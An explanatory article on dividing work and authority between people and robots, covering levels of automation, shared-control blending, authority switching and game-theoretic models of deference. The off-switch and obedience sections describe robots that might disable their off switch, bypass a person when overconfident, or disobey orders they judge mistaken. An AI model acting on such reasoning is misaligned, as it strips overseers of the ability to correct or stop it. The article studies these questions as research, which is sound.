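# Collaborative and substitutive human-robot relationships, and who should hold control

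## What collaboration, substitution and control mean

Robots are machines that sense their surroundings and act on them physically, with a computer guiding at least part of what they do. They weld car bodies, carry shelves across warehouses, hold surgical instruments and drive taxis. Researchers in human-robot interaction study how people and robots work together. Researchers in an older field, human factors, have studied how designers should divide work between people and machines of any kind since at least 1951.

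Writers in both fields often conflate two questions. The first is whether a person, a robot or both do the work. The second is who has authority, meaning who decides what the robot does and who can stop it. The two questions can have different answers. In a warehouse where software sends each worker to the next shelf, a person does the lifting but the software sets the order of the work. In an operating room, a robot's arm makes the incision while the surgeon directs its every movement.

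In collaboration, people and robots contribute to the same task or workflow. In substitution, a robot does work that a person used to do, and that person no longer takes part. Under absolute human control, a robot does only what a person directs and always yields to that person. Absolute human control concerns authority, so it can coexist with collaboration.

Whether a robot counts as collaborative or substitutive also depends on how much of the workplace one considers. Suppose a robot takes over driving screws on an assembly line while a worker still positions the parts. The two collaborate on the product, but the robot has substituted for the worker at one step. If the factory then needs one worker instead of two, the robot has only been a substitute for the worker who leaves.

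Some researchers dislike the word collaboration. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, argues that computers are not teammates or partners and should support human activity, with responsibility resting on people. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, think a machine can become a teammate, depending partly on how people experience it. Their example is a pilot who treats the autopilot as another cockpit control but would recoil if an autonomous drone replaced a trusted wingman on a dangerous mission. People and machines can contribute jointly to a task under either view.

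### Four layers of control

The question of who controls a robot rarely has a single answer, because control involves several separate decisions: how the robot moves, which human or robot on a team does each task (task allocation), when to stop the robot or override it by taking control unilaterally, and whether to deploy it at all.

A person, a robot or both can control the robot's movement. In teleoperation, a person controls it directly, nearby or from a distance. In supervisory control, the robot acts while a person watches and can intervene. Shared autonomy falls between the two, with the person's commands and the robot's own commands jointly determining what happens. *Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* (Farhadi, Rabiee et al., 2025) describes several ways to divide control. Designers can fix the division in advance, let control switch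 at set moments, or assign each party a different part of the movement, so that the person positions a robotic hand while the robot sets its grip. They can also blend both sets of commands continuously, using a rule, known as arbitration, for how much weight each receives.

The word "autonomy" is also ambiguous. Schermerhorn and Scheutz, in *Dynamic Robot Autonomy*, distinguish between a robot that works outside a person's direct control, one that follows orders but chooses the steps, and one that decides whether to follow an order at all. People's perception of a robot's autonomy is a separate matter. A robot that weighs each command against its other goals is of the third kind, so it does not meet the definition of absolute human control, even if it happens to obey every time.

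The table classifies five kinds of system by arrangement and layer. Products differ, so each row describes a typical case. A cobot is an industrial robot designed to work near people without a fence, whatever its effect on jobs. In remote assistance, a person at a distance gives advice or permission to a robot that otherwise acts by itself.

| System | Arrangement | Motion | Task allocation | Stopping or overriding | Deployment |
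|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surgeon-operated robot | Absolute human control | Surgeon, by teleoperation | Surgeon | Surgeon and operating-room staff | Hospital, within the regulator's approval |
| Factory cobot | Collaboration, sometimes with substitution at single steps | Robot, following a program that engineers wrote | Employer's engineers, in advance | Nearby worker; the robot's safety functions also stop it | Employer |
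| Robot that assigns tasks to workers | Collaboration | Workers move themselves; the robot moves itself | Robot | Supervisor, and workers if the employer lets them refuse | Employer |
| Driver-assistance system | Collaboration under supervisory control | Car, until the driver intervenes | Driver, who chooses when to switch it on | Driver, by steering, braking or switching it off | Carmaker and regulator, then the buyer |
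| Driverless taxi with remote assistance | Substitution for the driver | Car | Company's rules; the car requests help when it needs it | Car; passengers or remote staff can often request a stop | Company, usually with a regulator's permit |

No party holds all four layers in any row. The surgeon comes closest, but a hospital bought the machine and a regulator allowed its sale. The task-assigning robot may never touch a worker or restrict how anyone moves, but it has more influence over the working day than a cobot does. The driverless taxi replaces the driver, but people still take part in some decisions because remote staff respond to the queries it sends.

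### Lists, levels and stages

Research on dividing work between people and machines began with a 1951 report on air navigation and traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the report's eleven statements comparing people with machines. Six describe abilities in which people appeared to surpass the machines of the day: detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing large amounts of information and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively, and exercising judgment. The other five favour machines: responding quickly and applying great force smoothly, doing repetitive routine work, holding information briefly and then erasing it completely, reasoning deductively (including computation), and doing many things at once.

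Some of this is out of date, because computers now store and retrieve far more than any person can and recognise many kinds of pattern very well. Fitts and his co-authors expected this and warned that nobody could foresee what later machines would do. They also noted that cost, training and the need to maintain skills might matter when dividing work between people and machines.

Read literally, the list means that designers should automate whatever machines do better and leave the rest to people. De Winter and Dodou defend it more narrowly, as a theory that explains the choices designers already make. They argue that performance is the main reason for automation, though not the only one. Critics of the list object to comparing people with machines in the first place. As de Winter and Dodou recount, Sidney Dekker and David Woods attacked what human factors researchers call the "substitution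 myth", the belief that a machine can take over a task and leave everything else as it was. When a car takes over the steering, for example, the driver has to monitor it. Giving a computer a task also creates new human strengths and weaknesses, often ones that nobody anticipated.

Fitts's list concerns who should do the work. The scale that followed it concerns who decides. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, including their manipulator arms and sensors, and proposed ten levels of automation. In the version that later writers usually cite, they run as follows:

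1. The person makes every decision and takes every action without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts and informs the person only if it decides to.
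10. It decides and acts on its own and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 looks small on paper but has a large effect in practice, because the action now goes ahead if a distracted person does nothing, whereas at level 5 it would not.

Sheridan later wrote in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that his and Verplank's levels of automation were a response to the popular notion that a system was either automatic or not. They never intended the levels as guidance for design, but engineers used them that way. SAE, the carmakers' standards body, has its own version with six levels, from 0, where the driver does everything, to 5, where the car can drive anywhere a person could. A level 2 system can steer and control speed while the driver supervises, and a taxi that needs no driver within a certain area is at level 4.

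A single number for the level of automation does not show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides the work into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. Each stage can have its own level of automation. A collision warning automates the first two stages and leaves the braking to the driver, while automatic emergency braking also automates decision and action. The paper shares a premise with Fitts's critics, that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity".

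### Can automation and human control both be high?

The stages add detail, but each is still placed on a single scale from human to machine, where more automation means less human control. Shneiderman rejects that trade-off and puts automation and human control on separate axes. Piano playing and cycling combine high human control with little automation, and people like them that way. Airbags and pacemakers are highly automated and leave little human control, because they must act before anyone could intervene. A mousetrap has little of either. Shneiderman is interested in systems that have high levels of both, such as surgical robots, whose automation lets a surgeon make more precise cuts in places that are hard to reach.

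He also warns that automation is excessive when the people in charge do not know that it exists or how to switch it off, and that human control is excessive when nothing stops a foreseeable mistake. Aircraft prevent one such mistake with an interlock that lets pilots engage reverse thrust only once a sensor in the landing gear shows that the plane is on the ground.

Shneiderman's case is persuasive for whole systems but weaker for single decisions. In the surgical robot, automation steadies and scales the movement while the surgeon chooses where to cut, so the two high scores belong to different functions. But whether a car should brake in the next half second is a single decision. If the car's command overrides the driver's, the driver has less authority over that decision, however the rest of the car is designed. Much of the dispute disappears once one specifies the layer of control and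 the moment.

Matthew Johnson, Jeffrey Bradshaw and their colleagues also criticise the scales, starting from interdependence, the ways in which each party relies on the other to do its part. A robot that plans its own route may need a person to report that a door is locked, and that person needs to know where the robot is heading in order to redirect it. Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, summarises their "co-active design" as a method in which designers study this interaction to decide what to automate. A level from one to ten doesn't describe this interaction. It also implies that a more autonomous robot needs less coordination with people, when it may need more. Shneiderman cites the roboticist Robin Murphy's rule that deployed robots always fall short of the autonomy their makers aimed for, and that the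 shortfall exposes how poorly they coordinate with the people who must sort out the problem.

The defenders' best reply is that the scales help predict how people will perform with a system. *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, by Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, relies on a meta-analysis of 18 studies, which found that with a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less workload as long as the automation worked. When it failed, they performed worse, and they were less aware of what the system was doing. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect because taller trees fall harder. If it holds generally, a designer who knows only the degree of automation already knows something useful about the risk.

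Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that it holds outside the laboratory. Only four of the 18 studies used anyone other than students. For those four, they list twelve correlations between degree of automation and an outcome such as performance or workload, and ten are zero. A zero means that the study detected no significant difference, which can also happen because a study is small. They also report that several airlines wrote rigid definitions of automation levels into their policies and later dropped them, because pilots combine autopilot, automatic throttle and other features in ways that can't be ranked as levels.

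Jamieson and Skraaning also ran a simulator experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, whose awareness improved with more automation. Wickens and colleagues object that an experiment on the lumberjack effect has to make the automation fail. In this one, a valve failed to close, but the automation guiding the operators kept working. The objection is fair, but the effect's defenders have evidence mostly from students, and they accept that the question remains open for complex workplaces.

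Several researchers now give the scales a smaller role. Kaber, who defended them in a 2018 journal debate, would use levels early to sketch possible divisions of work, and interdependence analysis later, once there is a prototype to study. EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* quotes a more pessimistic Sheridan, who doubted that dividing functions between people and machines could become a science and expected design to remain mostly a matter of experience, art, and trial and error.

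### What written requirements give to people and to robots

While this debate continues, engineers who build robots for hospitals, factories or spacecraft already assign functions to humans or robots when they write requirements, which are statements of what a system must do. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, July 2026) sorts 361 of these requirements into 6 categories and 21 subcategories, using a NASA standard as the starting point. The team began with 72 candidate documents, read 42 in full and kept 14, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the standards body ISO. Two researchers extracted the requirements independently and initially agreed on 87%, and a third helped settle ambiguous cases.

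They then marked each subcategory as human-led, robot-led, shared, or a mixture. Four are purely human-led: restarting the robot after a stop, configuring it, choosing its level of automation, and the limits and support that apply to the human operator. Seven are purely robot-led. Five of these involve informing people: making data available, showing the system's status, announcing a change of mode, explaining a recommendation, and reporting when the system cannot handle a problem. The other two are entering a safe mode and monitoring the person's performance. The remaining ten subcategories are mixed and contain 204 of the 361 requirements, compared with 104 in the robot-led subcategories and 53 in the human-led ones.

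Those totals do not show that authority has passed to robots. Mavridou and colleagues equate "robot-led" with levels 7 to 10 on Sheridan's scale, where the computer acts without asking. But the largest robot-led subcategory, with 35 requirements, consists of status displays, and a robot that displays its battery charge takes no decision away from anyone. Here the one-dimensional scale blurs the difference between doing something and having authority over it.

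Failure handling shows more clearly how people and robots divide control. The robot detects the fault and puts itself into a safe state, a person usually chooses the response, and both carry it out. Override and shutdown are always either human-led or shared. Some of the five experts interviewed questioned the assumption that control runs only from person to robot, and described emergencies in which the robot might have to guide a person or briefly take over.

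To check the scheme, the team applied it to another 448 requirements from 19 sources in fields such as healthcare, defence and manufacturing. Of these, 412 fitted an existing subcategory. Very few covered the moments when authority changes hands: four concerned override and shutdown, three restarting, and one recovery from failure. Both collections draw on English-language and mostly Western documents, and the written requirements may differ from what engineers build. Even so, the low counts are striking because people tend to name these functions first when they talk about keeping control of a robot. None of the 21 subcategories covers the deployment layer, where someone decides whether to use the robot at all.

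## Mathematical models of when a person or a robot should have control

Few written requirements cover the moment when control passes between a person and a robot, but roboticists have modelled it mathematically for more than a decade. They derive a rule for who should have control from a few numbers, such as how sure the robot is of what the person wants, how often the person judges correctly, and how much is lost by changing who is in charge. The arithmetic is usually simple, but it is harder to tell whether the numbers match real people and robots.

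### Blending two commands

Suppose someone uses a joystick to steer a robot arm towards a bottle on a crowded table. The joystick is imprecise, and the robot's computer could calculate a better path if it had the right target. One solution is for the arm to carry out a weighted average of the two commands:

output = α × robot's command + (1 − α) × user's command

The weight α lies between 0 and 1. At 0 the user teleoperates the arm directly, and at 1 the joystick has no effect. *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2012) called this weighting "policy blending" and showed that it covers many earlier methods. For example, α is constant when a force field pushes a robot away from obstacles while someone steers it, and jumps from 0 to 1 when a robot takes over to complete a grasp.

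The computer first has to predict the user's goal. The path of the robot's hand so far is often a better clue than its distance from each object. Suppose the hand has travelled 30 centimetres and is now 25 centimetres from a cup and 40 from a bottle. Suppose also that the shortest routes from its starting point were 50 centimetres to the cup and 68 to the bottle. A user who wants the cup has therefore made a detour of 5 centimetres (30 + 25 − 50), while one who wants the bottle has made a detour of 2 (30 + 40 − 68). The bottle is the more likely goal, even though the cup is closer.

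Dragan and Srinivasa propose that α should rise with confidence in this prediction. One of their measures of confidence is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to the predicted goal and D is the distance beyond which confidence is zero. If D is 40 centimetres, confidence is 0 when the hand is 40 centimetres away and 0.75 when it is 10 centimetres away. Designers must also choose how steeply α rises. Dragan and Srinivasa call assistance timid if α stays small even when confidence is high, and aggressive if α is large even when confidence is low. After studying users, they concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that α should also depend on how far the robot can rely on the user. The mobile robot in *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) uses a simpler rule, a constant α of 0.5, which its developers chose heuristically.

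Dragan and Srinivasa also proved that, except in contrived cases, blending the user's and robot's commands cannot leave the robot permanently stuck. If the two commands cancel, the user can find another that moves the robot. This fails only if the robot's command opposes every possible input with exactly the weight needed to cancel it, or if the robot takes full control and stands still. The theorem does not guarantee that the robot will move somewhere safe.

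### When the average hits the obstacle

A powered wheelchair is moving forward at 1 metre per second towards a pillar 2 metres ahead. To get past, it has to be at least half a metre to one side by the time it reaches the pillar. The user steers left at 0.4 metres per second, and the computer steers right at the same speed. Either command alone would clear the pillar, because after two seconds the chair would be 0.8 metres to the side. But if the two commands are averaged (α = 0.5), the sideways motions cancel and the chair drives straight into the pillar.

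Most other weights also make the chair hit the pillar. The chair's sideways position on arrival is 1.6α − 0.8 metres, with negative numbers to the left, so it crashes at any α between about 0.19 and 0.81. Tying α to the computer's confidence doesn't help, because that confidence is about the goal, not the route. The user and the computer can agree that the chair should go to the door behind the pillar but still choose different sides of the pillar. As the computer's confidence in the door rises from 0 to 1, α passes through the whole range in which the chair crashes.

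Trautman (2015) analysed this failure in general terms in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*. If the weights are nearly equal, the average of two safe paths can be unsafe. If the robot's weight dominates, the robot overrides a good choice by the user, and if the user's weight dominates, the user gets no help. He proved that whenever either party has more than one plausible path, blending is in general suboptimal on a combined measure of safety, efficiency and agreement with the user, however one defines agreement. This is because the computer chooses its single best path before averaging, which discards other paths that may be almost as good.

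Trautman's remedy is to keep all the candidate paths and score each one by multiplying the computer's rating by the path's agreement with the user's steering. Suppose the computer rates the right path 1.0 and the left path 0.9, while agreement with the user's steering is 0.2 for the right and 1.0 for the left. The right path then scores 0.2 and the left 0.9, so the chair goes left, as the user wanted. Trautman also objects to predicting a goal from the user's input and then averaging the resulting command with that same input, because this counts the input twice. His argument is mathematical, and he ran no experiments.

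Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, tested a different remedy. Their robot selects its action after receiving the user's command, so it can evaluate what will actually happen. It assigns a probability to every possible goal and looks for the action with the lowest expected remaining cost across all of them, so it doesn't need to settle on one goal. An exact solution is intractable, so they approximate it. In one experiment, the robot held a fork and the user wanted one of several bites of food on a plate. Turning the fork the right way and moving towards the plate helps with every bite, so the robot could start immediately.

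In the feeding task, a method that waited for a confident prediction before helping took 29.4 seconds on average to reach its confidence threshold and assisted only 31% of the time. With the new method, users finished faster and used the joystick less. They preferred it for feeding but showed no significant preference in a simpler grasping task. Javdani and colleagues assume that users neither change their goal nor adjust their actions in response to the robot's help, but people often do adjust their actions.

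A simpler precaution is to check the blended path for collisions before carrying it out. *HI-DWA* (2022), a paper on robots that give a remote user a physical presence, says that two of the four path-blending systems it cites lack a proper collision check. As an alternative to blending, it describes a safeguard in which the user has full control until the robot detects a hazard and takes over. A safeguard would have prevented the wheelchair's collision, but the user no longer has absolute control, since the robot decides what counts as a hazard. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) combines the user's input with a set of basic movement routines instead of averaging two finished commands. Users had to intervene much less than in direct teleoperation, and task times did not differ significantly.

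Tests with noisier input show that α can be too low early on and too high later. In *Goal Estimation-based Adaptive Shared Control for Brain-Machine Interfaces Remote Robot Navigation* (2024), people steered a robot using brain signals. Some collisions happened at the start, when the user's commands dominated the blend and the computer could do little to correct them. Participants also mistook the computer's contribution for errors in reading their commands and responded by commanding the opposite direction, which may have slowed the robot further.

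*Robot Trajectron V2* (2025) reports the reverse problem in trials with monkeys. Some monkeys corrected their steering only when the robot was already close to the wrong target. By then the system's confidence in that target was so high that the correction had too little effect, and the robot got stuck there. The paper attributes this type of failure to the system and two other types to the monkeys. A proof that some command can free the robot is of limited use if the user doesn't find that command in time.

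### Giving control to one party at a time

Users of a blended system also have to keep issuing commands, which is tiring over long periods. *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, August 2026) instead presents a model, Flip-Team, in which one party has control while the other stands by.

The model has two states, one where the person has control and one where the robot does. In each time step, the person and the robot can each stay idle or act to change the state. If the person has control, it passes to the robot only when both act, so the robot can never seize it. If the robot has control, the person is certain to get it when both act. If only the person acts, the attempted override succeeds with probability p.

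Each step has a running cost, which depends on who has control and covers things like energy use and deviation from the target. Acting to change the state adds a cost of h for the person, who has to turn their attention to the robot, or a for the robot. The person and the robot share the objective of minimising the total cost.

Suppose the robot has control. Let S be the expected saving if the person takes over, meaning the expected future cost under the robot minus the expected future cost under the person. An attempted override costs h whether or not it succeeds, and it produces the saving with probability p. Its expected net gain is therefore pS − h, and the attempt pays when

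S ≥ h/p

If h is 2 and an override succeeds half the time, the saving must be at least h/p, or 4. If the override succeeds nine times in ten, a saving of about 2.2 is enough. At p = 0.1 the threshold is 20, so a person with a very unreliable override should tolerate much worse performance from the robot before trying to override it. The arithmetic is correct, but the obvious response is to repair the override. The threshold also matters little when a mistake could kill someone, because the saving is then far larger than any plausible value of h/p. The rule is most useful for smaller inefficiencies.

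The person can also choose an agreed handoff, which always works and has a net gain of S − h − a. The table compares the options for h = 2, a = 3 and p = 0.5.

| Expected saving S | Do nothing | Override | Agreed handoff | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | −0.5 | −2 | Do nothing |
| 5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | Override |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 3 | Agreed handoff |

An override is the best choice only when S lies between h/p and a/(1 − p), here between 4 and 6. Above 6, agreement is better because its certainty justifies a. If a is small, agreement is so easy to reach that overriding is never the best choice. The range exists only when p is at least h/(h + a), so with h = 2 and p = 0.5, a has to be at least 2.

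The published theorem prescribes an agreed handoff whenever its conditions for doing nothing or overriding fail, even when the handoff costs more than it saves. For example, with h = 2, a = 1, p = 0.5 and S = 2.5, it prescribes a handoff that costs 3 and saves 2.5. Requiring S to be at least h + a for a handoff fixes this without changing the h/p rule for choosing between an override and doing nothing.

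The meaning of p raises a deeper problem. In this paper it is the person's propensity to override, which might be low because they are tired or trust the robot too much. A companion paper, *Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026), defines it as the chance that an attempted override succeeds, which depends on factors such as interface delays. Both papers use the same equations, but these fit the second definition better, because a person incurs h when an attempted override fails but not when they never try. If h were incurred only when someone actually took over, the expected net gain would be p(S − h), and the override would be worthwhile whenever S was at least h, so p would not affect the threshold.

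### What the switching tests measured

Banik and Hovakimyan tested the model on a simulated quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, that had to descend to a target altitude in three seconds. A control formula stood in for the person. It brought the drone to its target quickly but at a high cost, while the robot's formula was slower and had a lower cost. The researchers set p by hand at 0.3 for the start of the descent, 0.7 for the middle and 0.4 for the end, to imitate changes in attention.

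Over 1,000 simulated runs, Flip-Team's average total cost was 40.5, which is 6% lower than with the human formula always in control (43.2) and 11% lower than with the robot's formula always in control (45.6). The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which contradicts its results table. Switching to the human formula whenever the drone was far from its target did worst, at 55.3. That comparison is probably the most useful for designers, because this kind of rule is intuitive but did worse than never switching.

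The companion paper simulates a car keeping to its lane. Flip-Team's worst-case cost was 18.65% lower than with the robot always in control. Leaving the human formula in control throughout lowered it by 17.64%, so switching added very little. The override contributed nothing, because with the costs in this test it would be the best choice only if p were at least two-thirds, and the researchers had set p at 0.6.

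Nobody has calibrated p on real operators for this model, and Banik and Hovakimyan leave that to future work. They suggest estimating it from how often a person overrides the robot when there is an opportunity. This would measure the propensity to intervene, their first definition of p, but would not distinguish an inattentive operator from one who saw no reason to act. The value of p is also unlikely to stay constant, because in the studies behind the lumberjack effect, people with more automation were less aware of what the system was doing when it failed.

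In *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, a report on software agents as well as robots, Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) point out that passing a decision to a person doesn't help if that person lacks the context, time or expertise to make it. In the terms of Flip-Team, an override might succeed every time (a high p) and still save nothing (S is not positive), because the person who takes over performs no better than the robot.

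The model also assumes that the person and the robot want the same thing. An earlier version, *Flip Co-op* (2025), allows their goals to differ somewhat and reports that the problem remains tractable.

### Letting a person switch the robot off

A robot whose goals differ from a person's may have a reason to prevent an override. A robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee can't succeed if it is switched off, so if it is capable enough, it might disable the switch, even though nobody programmed it to protect itself. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would have an incentive to leave the switch alone.

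In their game, the robot aims to benefit the person but is uncertain what would do so. It can take a particular action immediately, without consulting the person; switch itself off, which is worth 0; or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting immediately yields 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average. If the robot defers to someone who always judges correctly, that person allows the good actions and blocks the bad ones, for an average of 6. Now suppose that the person judges correctly with probability q. They allow a good action with probability q and mistakenly allow a bad one with probability 1 − q, so deferring yields

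0.6 × q × 10 − 0.4 × (1 − q) × 10 = 10q − 4

This is more than 2 when q exceeds 0.6. A person who is right 80% of the time raises the average to 4, while one who decides by flipping a coin lowers it to 1. The threshold is 0.6 because that is the probability that the action is good, and therefore the probability that the robot is right if it simply goes ahead. When the possible gain and loss are equal and the action is more likely to be good than bad, the robot should defer if the person is more likely to be right than that.

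Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that deferring to a perfectly rational person is never worse than the alternatives, whatever the robot's beliefs. If the robot thinks the action might be either good or bad, deferring is strictly better. The person's decision serves as free and reliable information, which can improve a choice but never worsen it. The argument fails when the switch-off is unrelated to the action's value, as when lightning cuts the power.

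The researchers assume that fallible people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In their model, a person allows an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)), where a larger β means worse judgment. With β = 10, the person judges correctly about 73% of the time when the stakes are 10, but only 55% of the time when they are 2. This assumption is generous, because people sometimes make serious mistakes about important things. The researchers' example of a person who shouldn't have an off switch is a toddler alone in a self-driving car.

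They also derive a general formula for a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ²:

incentive to defer = σ² × responsiveness − |μ| × probability of correction

Responsiveness is how strongly, on average, the person's willingness to allow the action rises with the action's value. A correction is a decision by the person that goes against the robot's best guess. The robot's incentive to defer to the person is stronger when the robot is more uncertain and the person has better judgment, and weaker when the robot expects the action to be very good or very bad.

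### Overconfident robots and wrong values

The calculation depends on the robot's probabilities being right. Suppose the true probability that the action is good is still 0.6, but the robot estimates it at 0.95, and the person judges correctly 80% of the time. The robot calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 2 and deferring 4. The robot bypasses the person and does worse, even though it is trying to help them and estimates their reliability accurately.

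Designers can't solve this by making robots as uncertain as possible. A robot that put the probability at 0.5 would defer to someone who is right only 55% of the time, which yields 1.5 instead of 2. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in simulations that excess uncertainty makes a robot less useful, especially when it has more actions to choose from. They also acknowledge that in their game, the person's decision is the robot's only source of information about what the person wants. If the robot had other sources, it might disable its switch, gather the information and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

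A robot can also misjudge what people value. Suppose a hospital delivery robot accounts for time and energy but not noise, and that noise lowers the value to patients by 6 every time the robot takes a certain corridor. The robot still calculates +10 or −10, but the true values are +4 and −16. Taking the corridor is therefore worth −4 on average, although the robot calculates 2. Deferring to a nurse who judges correctly with probability q is worth 8.8q − 6.4, which beats taking the corridor whenever q is above about 0.27, but the robot still defers only when q is above 0.6. With a nurse who is right 55% of the time, it would take the corridor and lose 4 on average. Deferring would lose about 1.6, and doing nothing would be best.

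Later work keeps the basic question but models the person differently. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) reformulates the problem so that chance first sets the action's value, which the robot cannot see. It confirms that a robot has less incentive to allow a switch-off if it is very sure of what the person wants and knows the person to be irrational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) criticises an earlier version for representing an irrational person as someone who tries to make themselves worse off. Real people more often reason imperfectly than work against their own interests, so the paper models them as boundedly rational and treats their behaviour as a signal of preferences that the robot can't observe directly. It also considers options that a person cannot rank, which a single number such as q does not cover.

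### Should a robot obey orders?

Allowing a switch-off is a weaker requirement than obedience, because a robot could leave its off switch alone and still ignore every instruction. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and can either follow it or do something else. The person and the robot share the goal of doing what is best for the person. Only the person knows what that is, but they may give a bad order by mistake. The robot can learn about their preferences from their orders.

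Suppose someone asks a coffee machine for 2 sugars every morning for a month and then one day for 22. The last order is probably a slip, and a machine that has learned from the earlier ones can serve the person better by putting in 2. Milli and colleagues proved that a robot with an accurate model of the person, acting on its best estimate of their preferences, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys. If the person ever makes mistakes, the first robot does better on average because it sometimes disobeys.

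In their simulations, the robot obeyed less and less as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were actually best. The worse the person's judgment, the more this helped in the long run. But erratic orders are poor evidence of what someone wants, so the benefit took longer to appear.

The proof assumes that the robot has an accurate model of human preferences, but Milli and colleagues think a real robot's model will almost certainly be wrong in some respect. They simulated robots whose models left out features the person cared about, like the hospital robot that ignored noise. These robots obeyed less than they should have, because sensible orders looked like mistakes, and some did worse than a blindly obedient robot. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than necessary but still benefited from being able to disobey. Designers who are unsure whether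 people care about a feature should therefore include it in the model.

The robot can also misjudge how error-prone the person is. This changes how the theoretically optimal robot behaves, but not how a simpler maximum-likelihood robot does. The simpler robot adopts whichever preferences would make the person's orders so far most probable, and it follows the person's first order unless no possible preferences could justify it.

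Milli and colleagues use that property to test whether the robot's model is missing features. For the first ten rounds, the robot obeys every order and calculates whether it would have followed that order had it come first. If it would often have disobeyed, its model is probably missing something, and it goes on obeying. In simulations, this robot did better than the ordinary version when features were missing and just as well when they weren't. However, the simulated people made mistakes in exactly the way the model assumed, and real people may not.

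Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but that for now they should err on the side of obedience. They support the first claim with a theorem about robots with accurate models, and the second with simulations of robots with inaccurate ones. Simulations are weaker evidence than a theorem, but they are the better guide here because today's robots more closely resemble the inaccurate ones. The theorem also does not specify whose orders a robot should follow. Milli and colleagues think a self-driving car should yield when its owner takes over because it is going too fast in the snow, but not when a child accidentally switches it to manual. The car therefore has to identify who is giving the order as well as estimate what they want.

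### Absolute human control as a special case

Absolute human control is an extreme setting in these models. In blending, it means setting α = 0, and in Milli and colleagues' model, it means the robot is blindly obedient. Flip-Team allows it only if p is 1 and the person never agrees to hand over control. Otherwise, the robot sometimes does not yield. In the off-switch game, the person can veto an action the robot proposes but does not direct everything it does.

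When people are fallible, none of the models makes full human control best in all circumstances, but they do support it when the robot's information is poor enough. If the robot's predictions are no better than chance, α should be 0, and if its understanding of human values omits something important, it may do better to obey. This practical argument for human control weakens as robots improve. Someone who thinks people should have authority over machines even when the machines would choose better needs a moral argument, because the models measure only results.

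One could change that by giving control a value of its own. In the off-switch example, suppose that the time and interruption involved in asking the person reduce the payoff by c, and that the person values making the decision at v. Deferring is then worth 10q − 4 − c + v, which is better than acting when q exceeds 0.6 + (c − v)/10. With c = 1 and v = 3, the threshold falls from 0.6 to 0.4, so the robot should defer even to someone who is wrong slightly more often than not. *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (Collier, Narayan and Admoni, 2025) gives some reason to think that v is above zero. Users in the study set α themselves, and more robot autonomy improved performance but reduced their sense of agency.

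The off-switch game and Milli and colleagues' model also assume that the robot serves the person giving it instructions. A warehouse robot serves the employer, who may want it to keep moving when the worker beside it wants it to stop. A driverless taxi's best action for its passengers may be bad for a cyclist, and a two-player game does not include the cyclist. When a decision affects more than one person, q is no longer a single number, because the decision can be correct for one person and wrong for another.

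The manufacturer or the employer usually chooses the settings, including the distance at which a robot starts to assist, the reliability of its override and the list of things it treats as valuable. A worker who can take the joystick at any time but can't change α has less control over the robot's motion than they appear to have.

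## Moral and social arguments for each arrangement

People who defend human control on moral grounds appeal mainly to responsibility and respect, while supporters of collaboration appeal to skill and meaningful work. Some supporters of substitution would welcome machines taking over most work.

The care of older people is a useful test because robots can take on very different roles in it. A care home might have three robots. A lifting robot moves residents between bed and chair, with a carer beside it. A companion robot, shaped like an animal, responds to touch and speech. A third robot washes, dresses and feeds residents in place of a carer.

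### Responsibility gaps

Suppose the lifting robot learns from each lift how fast it can move people, then moves too fast and injures a resident's shoulder. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that in such a case there may be nobody to blame. His first premise is that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, meaning they knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives. His second is that nobody has this control over some machines that keep learning while in use. The manufacturer can't predict what the machine will learn. The operator often can't supervise it either, because it works too fast, has more information than the operator, or is used where there is no expert. He concludes that nobody is responsible for some of the harm these machines do, and that blaming someone anyway would be unjust.

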